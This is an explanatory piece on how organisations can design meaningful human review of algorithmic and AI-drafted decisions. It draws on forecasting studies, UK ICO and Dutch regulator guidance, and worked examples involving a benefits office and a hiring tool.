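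### Banning small changes, or allowing only small ones

Small adjustments to sales forecasts rarely help much, so a company might ban them. Goodwin, Fildes and two colleagues tested such a ban in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (2011). Participants received demand forecasts for products that were sometimes promoted. The software prevented one group from making small adjustments and advised another to adjust only when there was a promotion. A third group had neither limits nor advice.

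Neither approach improved accuracy. The ban reduced unnecessary adjustments, but it also deterred useful ones and led people to make others too large, which made the forecasts worse. A planner who wants to add 4 percent but must add at least 10 can either do nothing or add too much. The advice encouraged people to adjust at the right times, but they often ignored it and found it less acceptable than the ban.

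Allowing people to make only small changes may help them accept a good algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) paid people to predict students' maths test results accurately. Participants could choose between their own predictions and those of an imperfect statistical model. About a third chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each one by up to ten percentile points. In another experiment, about 70 percent chose the model when they could adjust its predictions by up to two points, compared with 47 percent when they couldn't adjust them.

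A needless change can therefore be worth tolerating if someone would otherwise reject the whole forecast. The caseworker's problem is different, though. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could refuse to use the model and had no manager to impress, so the results concern trust and a wish for control. A caseworker who already accepts 98 percent of drafts doesn't need permission to make small edits as an incentive to accept more.

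Limiting the changes reviewers can make also raises a legal problem. The ICO's draft guidance says a reviewer should have the discretion and authority to alter the decision. If a caseworker could change an award only by £5 or less, or only by more than £50, the office would struggle to show that the caseworker had this authority. A ban on purely stylistic edits to letters would be safer because it wouldn't affect what anyone receives. Translation clients already ask for something similar in light post-editing. But someone would have to decide whether making a sentence clearer counts as a purely stylistic edit.

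### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer can decide a case before seeing the AI's answer. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, calls this "cognitive forcing" and suggests that reviewers make several decisions this way, so that the organisation can compare them with the algorithm's. If the reviewer and the algorithm reach the same decision, the log contains good evidence that the reviewer thought about the case, even though nothing changed.

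Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's advice can reduce excessive trust in it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of making people think before relying on an AI system. In their experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most.

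Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer can also cause needless changes, because it gives them an answer of their own to defend. The freelancers in Almog's study answered first and then kept too many of their own answers, even when nobody could see whether they had switched. Answering first in every case also loses most of the time the AI was supposed to save. Doing so in a random 5 or 10 percent of cases may be enough to show whether a reviewer can do the job. In the other cases, the reviewer can start from the AI's draft.

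### Averaging the two answers

*Integrating management judgment and statistical methods to improve short-term forecasts* (Goodwin, 2002) distinguishes voluntary methods, in which people decide how to use a statistical forecast, from mechanical ones, in which a formula combines the forecast with their judgment. The simplest formula is an average. *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990) compared managers, statistical models and combinations of the two in five business forecasting situations. The combination was always better than either alone, and on average it explained 16 percent more of the variation in results than the better of the two. Equal weights worked well.

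Averaging the original and adjusted forecasts limits the damage from a needless change. In Fildes and Goodwin's example, a forecast was raised from 600 units to 650, but sales were 580. Using the average of 625 cuts the error from 70 units to 45.

Petropoulos and colleagues' score for an adjustment, *β*, equals 1 when the change removes the whole error. If the company halves the change, the remaining error, as a share of the software's original error, is:

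|1 − *β*/2|

A halved adjustment improves the forecast whenever *β* is between 0 and 4, while a full adjustment does so only between 0 and 2. Averaging can therefore turn an adjustment that was in the right direction but three times too large into an improvement. However, it also halves adjustments that were exactly right. A change in the wrong direction still makes the forecast worse, but by half as much.

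Planners may learn to get around the formula, for example by asking for 100 extra units when they want 50. The method also works only for numbers, since nobody can average two letters or a yes and a no.

For decisions about individuals, mechanical averaging probably doesn't count as meaningful human involvement in the UK. The ICO's draft says that the rules on automated decisions still apply if a person only supplies data and the system then decides. A caseworker whose score goes into a formula has some influence, but the formula determines the final decision. An office could solve this by letting the caseworker override the average, but that would bring back the temptation to make needless changes.

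### Giving reviewers the cases where they can help

Another approach is to let people intervene only where they are likely to know more than the system. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at an auto parts chain where merchants could override a data-driven tool's decisions about which products to stock. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall. But they increased it for products whose sales were still growing, perhaps because the tool had little sales history for them and the merchants knew something about future demand. A company with these results could keep overrides for new products and restrict them for established ones.

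By contrast, profits rose at the spare-parts chain where merchants could override the forecasts that went into its algorithm. Letting people correct a calculation's inputs may be safer than letting them replace its result, although the two experiments differed in other ways. Neither experiment measured whether merchants overrode the tools to look useful.

A system can also estimate its own uncertainty and send only doubtful cases to a person. *Graphical adjustment of statistical forecasts* (1989) offers limited evidence for this design. Twelve people adjusted forecasts of artificial data for which the researcher knew the best possible forecast. Their changes made little difference to accuracy when the original forecasts were nearly perfect, but improved it when the originals were worse.

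Suppose the benefits office's system flags 200 of its 1,000 monthly drafts as uncertain, and these contain 16 of the 20 errors. The caseworker, who has time to read 300 files, reads all the flagged drafts and a random 100 of the rest. On average, that catches 16.5 errors a month, compared with six from reading 300 files picked at random.

Selective review should also reduce the pressure to invent changes, because caseworkers are more likely to have real corrections to show a manager. A caseworker who catches every error has a 36 percent chance of finding nothing to correct in 50 drafts, but only a 1.5 percent chance if all 50 are flagged.

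People may also find such work more satisfying. The participants in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* had 20 minutes to oversee the marking of 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many found checking every answer ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as making sure borderline cases got fair marks.

The method fails if the system is confidently wrong. In this example, the 800 drafts the system didn't flag contain four errors a month. The random checks will find only one every two months, but over a year they will give the office a rough estimate of how many errors it is missing. Cases that are hard for the system may also be hard for people, as in the retail experiment, where human intervention helped least with short-term forecasts in uncertain conditions.

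### Does the law allow selective review?

Under the UK draft guidance, spot checks are not enough for the office to describe the unchecked decisions as human ones, but the guidance does not rule out this approach. The 700 drafts that nobody read are solely automated decisions, and under the law in force since February 2026 the office may often make such decisions if it provides the required safeguards.

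The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* warns organisations not to confuse "human involvement", which keeps a decision from being solely automated, with "human intervention", a safeguard that people have a right to after an automated decision. The office must also tell claimants about the decision and let them comment on and contest it. These safeguards help people who realise something is wrong, but some claimants won't notice a small underpayment or won't feel able to complain.

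A disability benefit would be harder to handle this way because the system would use health information. The office would need either explicit consent or a legal basis together with a condition of substantial public interest. In the EU, the office would need one of Article 22's exceptions whatever data the system used. Rijo notes that an organisation relying on a contract or consent must also let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

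The law can therefore push an office towards a worse kind of review. If the office wants all 1,000 decisions to count as human, someone has to consider every draft, including hundreds that are almost certainly right. With only 50 hours available, each file gets three minutes. Reading the 300 files that most need attention properly would catch more errors, but it would put the other 700 in the restricted category. The UK has made it easier to choose this selective review, although its guidance could still change. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

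### Hiding agreement rates from managers

Making reviewers' choices less visible might remove one reason for needless changes. The freelancers in Almog's study made more bad overrides when an evaluator could see how often they switched to the AI's answer. If a caseworker's manager saw only how many final decisions were right, the caseworker would gain nothing from a token edit.

But hiding the rate completely would also protect a caseworker who approves everything without reading it. It would rule out the regular risk reports on routine agreement that the ICO wanted, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

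An organisation could give each reviewer's agreement rate to an independent auditor and show the line manager only the team's accuracy. If a rate were unusually high, the auditor would read the reviewer's notes and check their results on planted cases, but would never ask for more overrides. This seems compatible with the ICO's advice, which requires monitoring but, as reported, doesn't require line managers to see the figures.

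Nobody has shown that this arrangement would work. In a team of two, a manager could easily guess who agreed more often. Reviewers might also doubt that the figures would stay with the auditor. People in Almog's video-call experiment changed their behaviour even for a stranger who had no power over them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm, but says that how an organisation conducts and explains the monitoring can help prevent this.

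### Checking the system instead of each case

Green's proposal to make agencies prove that their oversight works would move some of the burden from individual reviewers to the organisation, which can look for patterns across cases. Suppose 15 of the 20 wrong drafts each month come from one mistake in how the system treats rent. An engineer could fix that mistake once instead of leaving a caseworker to correct it 15 times a month.

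This kind of oversight gives people a better way to show that they are useful. An auditor who reports that the system's error rate is still 2 percent has done something valuable without changing anything. The ICO's checklist recommends setting a target accuracy rate and an acceptable tolerance, reporting test results to senior managers, and considering manual review if the system falls outside the limits. An auditor can apply these written standards without having to find fault.

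Auditors could still feel pressure to recommend pointless changes to a system, and a bad change would affect everyone the system makes decisions about. Auditors also can't help a person whose unusual case is one of the errors they consider acceptable, so system-wide checks need a way for individuals to complain. These checks don't turn unreviewed decisions into human ones under data protection law, or replace the overseers the AI Act will require.

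### A review process for one hiring tool

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to recommend which job applicants to interview. It first removes applicants who lack a legally required driving licence. The ICO's draft doesn't treat automatically applying a simple rule that a person has set as a separate decision by the system. After this step, 400 applicants remain, and the tool marks 60 green, 100 amber and 240 red, as in the earlier hiring example.

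The employer wants every decision to count as human, so two recruiters divide the applications and read them all. At five minutes per application, this takes just over 33 hours in total. For each application, they see the applicant's answers and CV, and the tool's recommendation. The applications appear in random order so that the red ones don't all come at the end of a tiring day. The screen shows the recommendation in plain words because the Dutch regulator warns that colours can influence reviewers, and that a red score may suggest guilt where there is none.

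For a random 40 applications, the recruiter decides before seeing the tool's recommendation. In every case, the recruiter writes one specific sentence supporting the final decision, whether or not it matches the recommendation. Changing a recommendation takes one extra click and needs nobody's permission.

The employer also mixes in 12 invented applications. The tool's recommendation is wrong for six of them and right for the other six. The recruiters know that some applications are tests and roughly how rare they are. The software removes the invented applicants before anyone arranges interviews.

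Afterwards, two experienced colleagues recheck all the applications on which a recruiter disagreed with the tool, along with a random sample of the others. They don't see either earlier decision. The results might look like this:

| What the colleagues or the test checked | Result | What the employer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 changed recommendations | 22 changes were right, 7 were wrong and 3 were too close to call | Override precision was 69 percent |
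| 60 of the 368 accepted recommendations | 1 was wrong | The recruiters probably missed about six errors, but could have missed more than 30 |
| 12 invented applications | The recruiters caught 5 of 6 errors and left 5 of 6 right answers alone | There are too few cases to judge either recruiter |

The review corrected 15 more decisions than it made wrong, and this net gain is the equivalent of forecast value added. An independent auditor sees each recruiter's figures, while the hiring manager sees only the shortlist, the reasons and the combined results. If the tool improves and the recruiters change only five recommendations next time, nobody asks them to explain the drop unless results on the rechecks or planted cases also get worse.

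The employer uses the same records to look for faults in the tool, such as repeatedly underrating people with career breaks. It also checks for bias every month. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* lists this among the ICO's expectations of employers that automate recruitment decisions. The parts of this process each have some support from research or regulators, but nobody has tested them together.

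Employers could instead let the tool reject most red applicants automatically. The ICO allows this if they apply the safeguards for automated decisions. Recruiters would read the 160 green and amber applications and a random 40 of the red ones, which would halve their reading time. If the tool wrongly marks 12 good applicants red, the random sample would include two of them on average. The rest would get a second look only if they challenged the decision.
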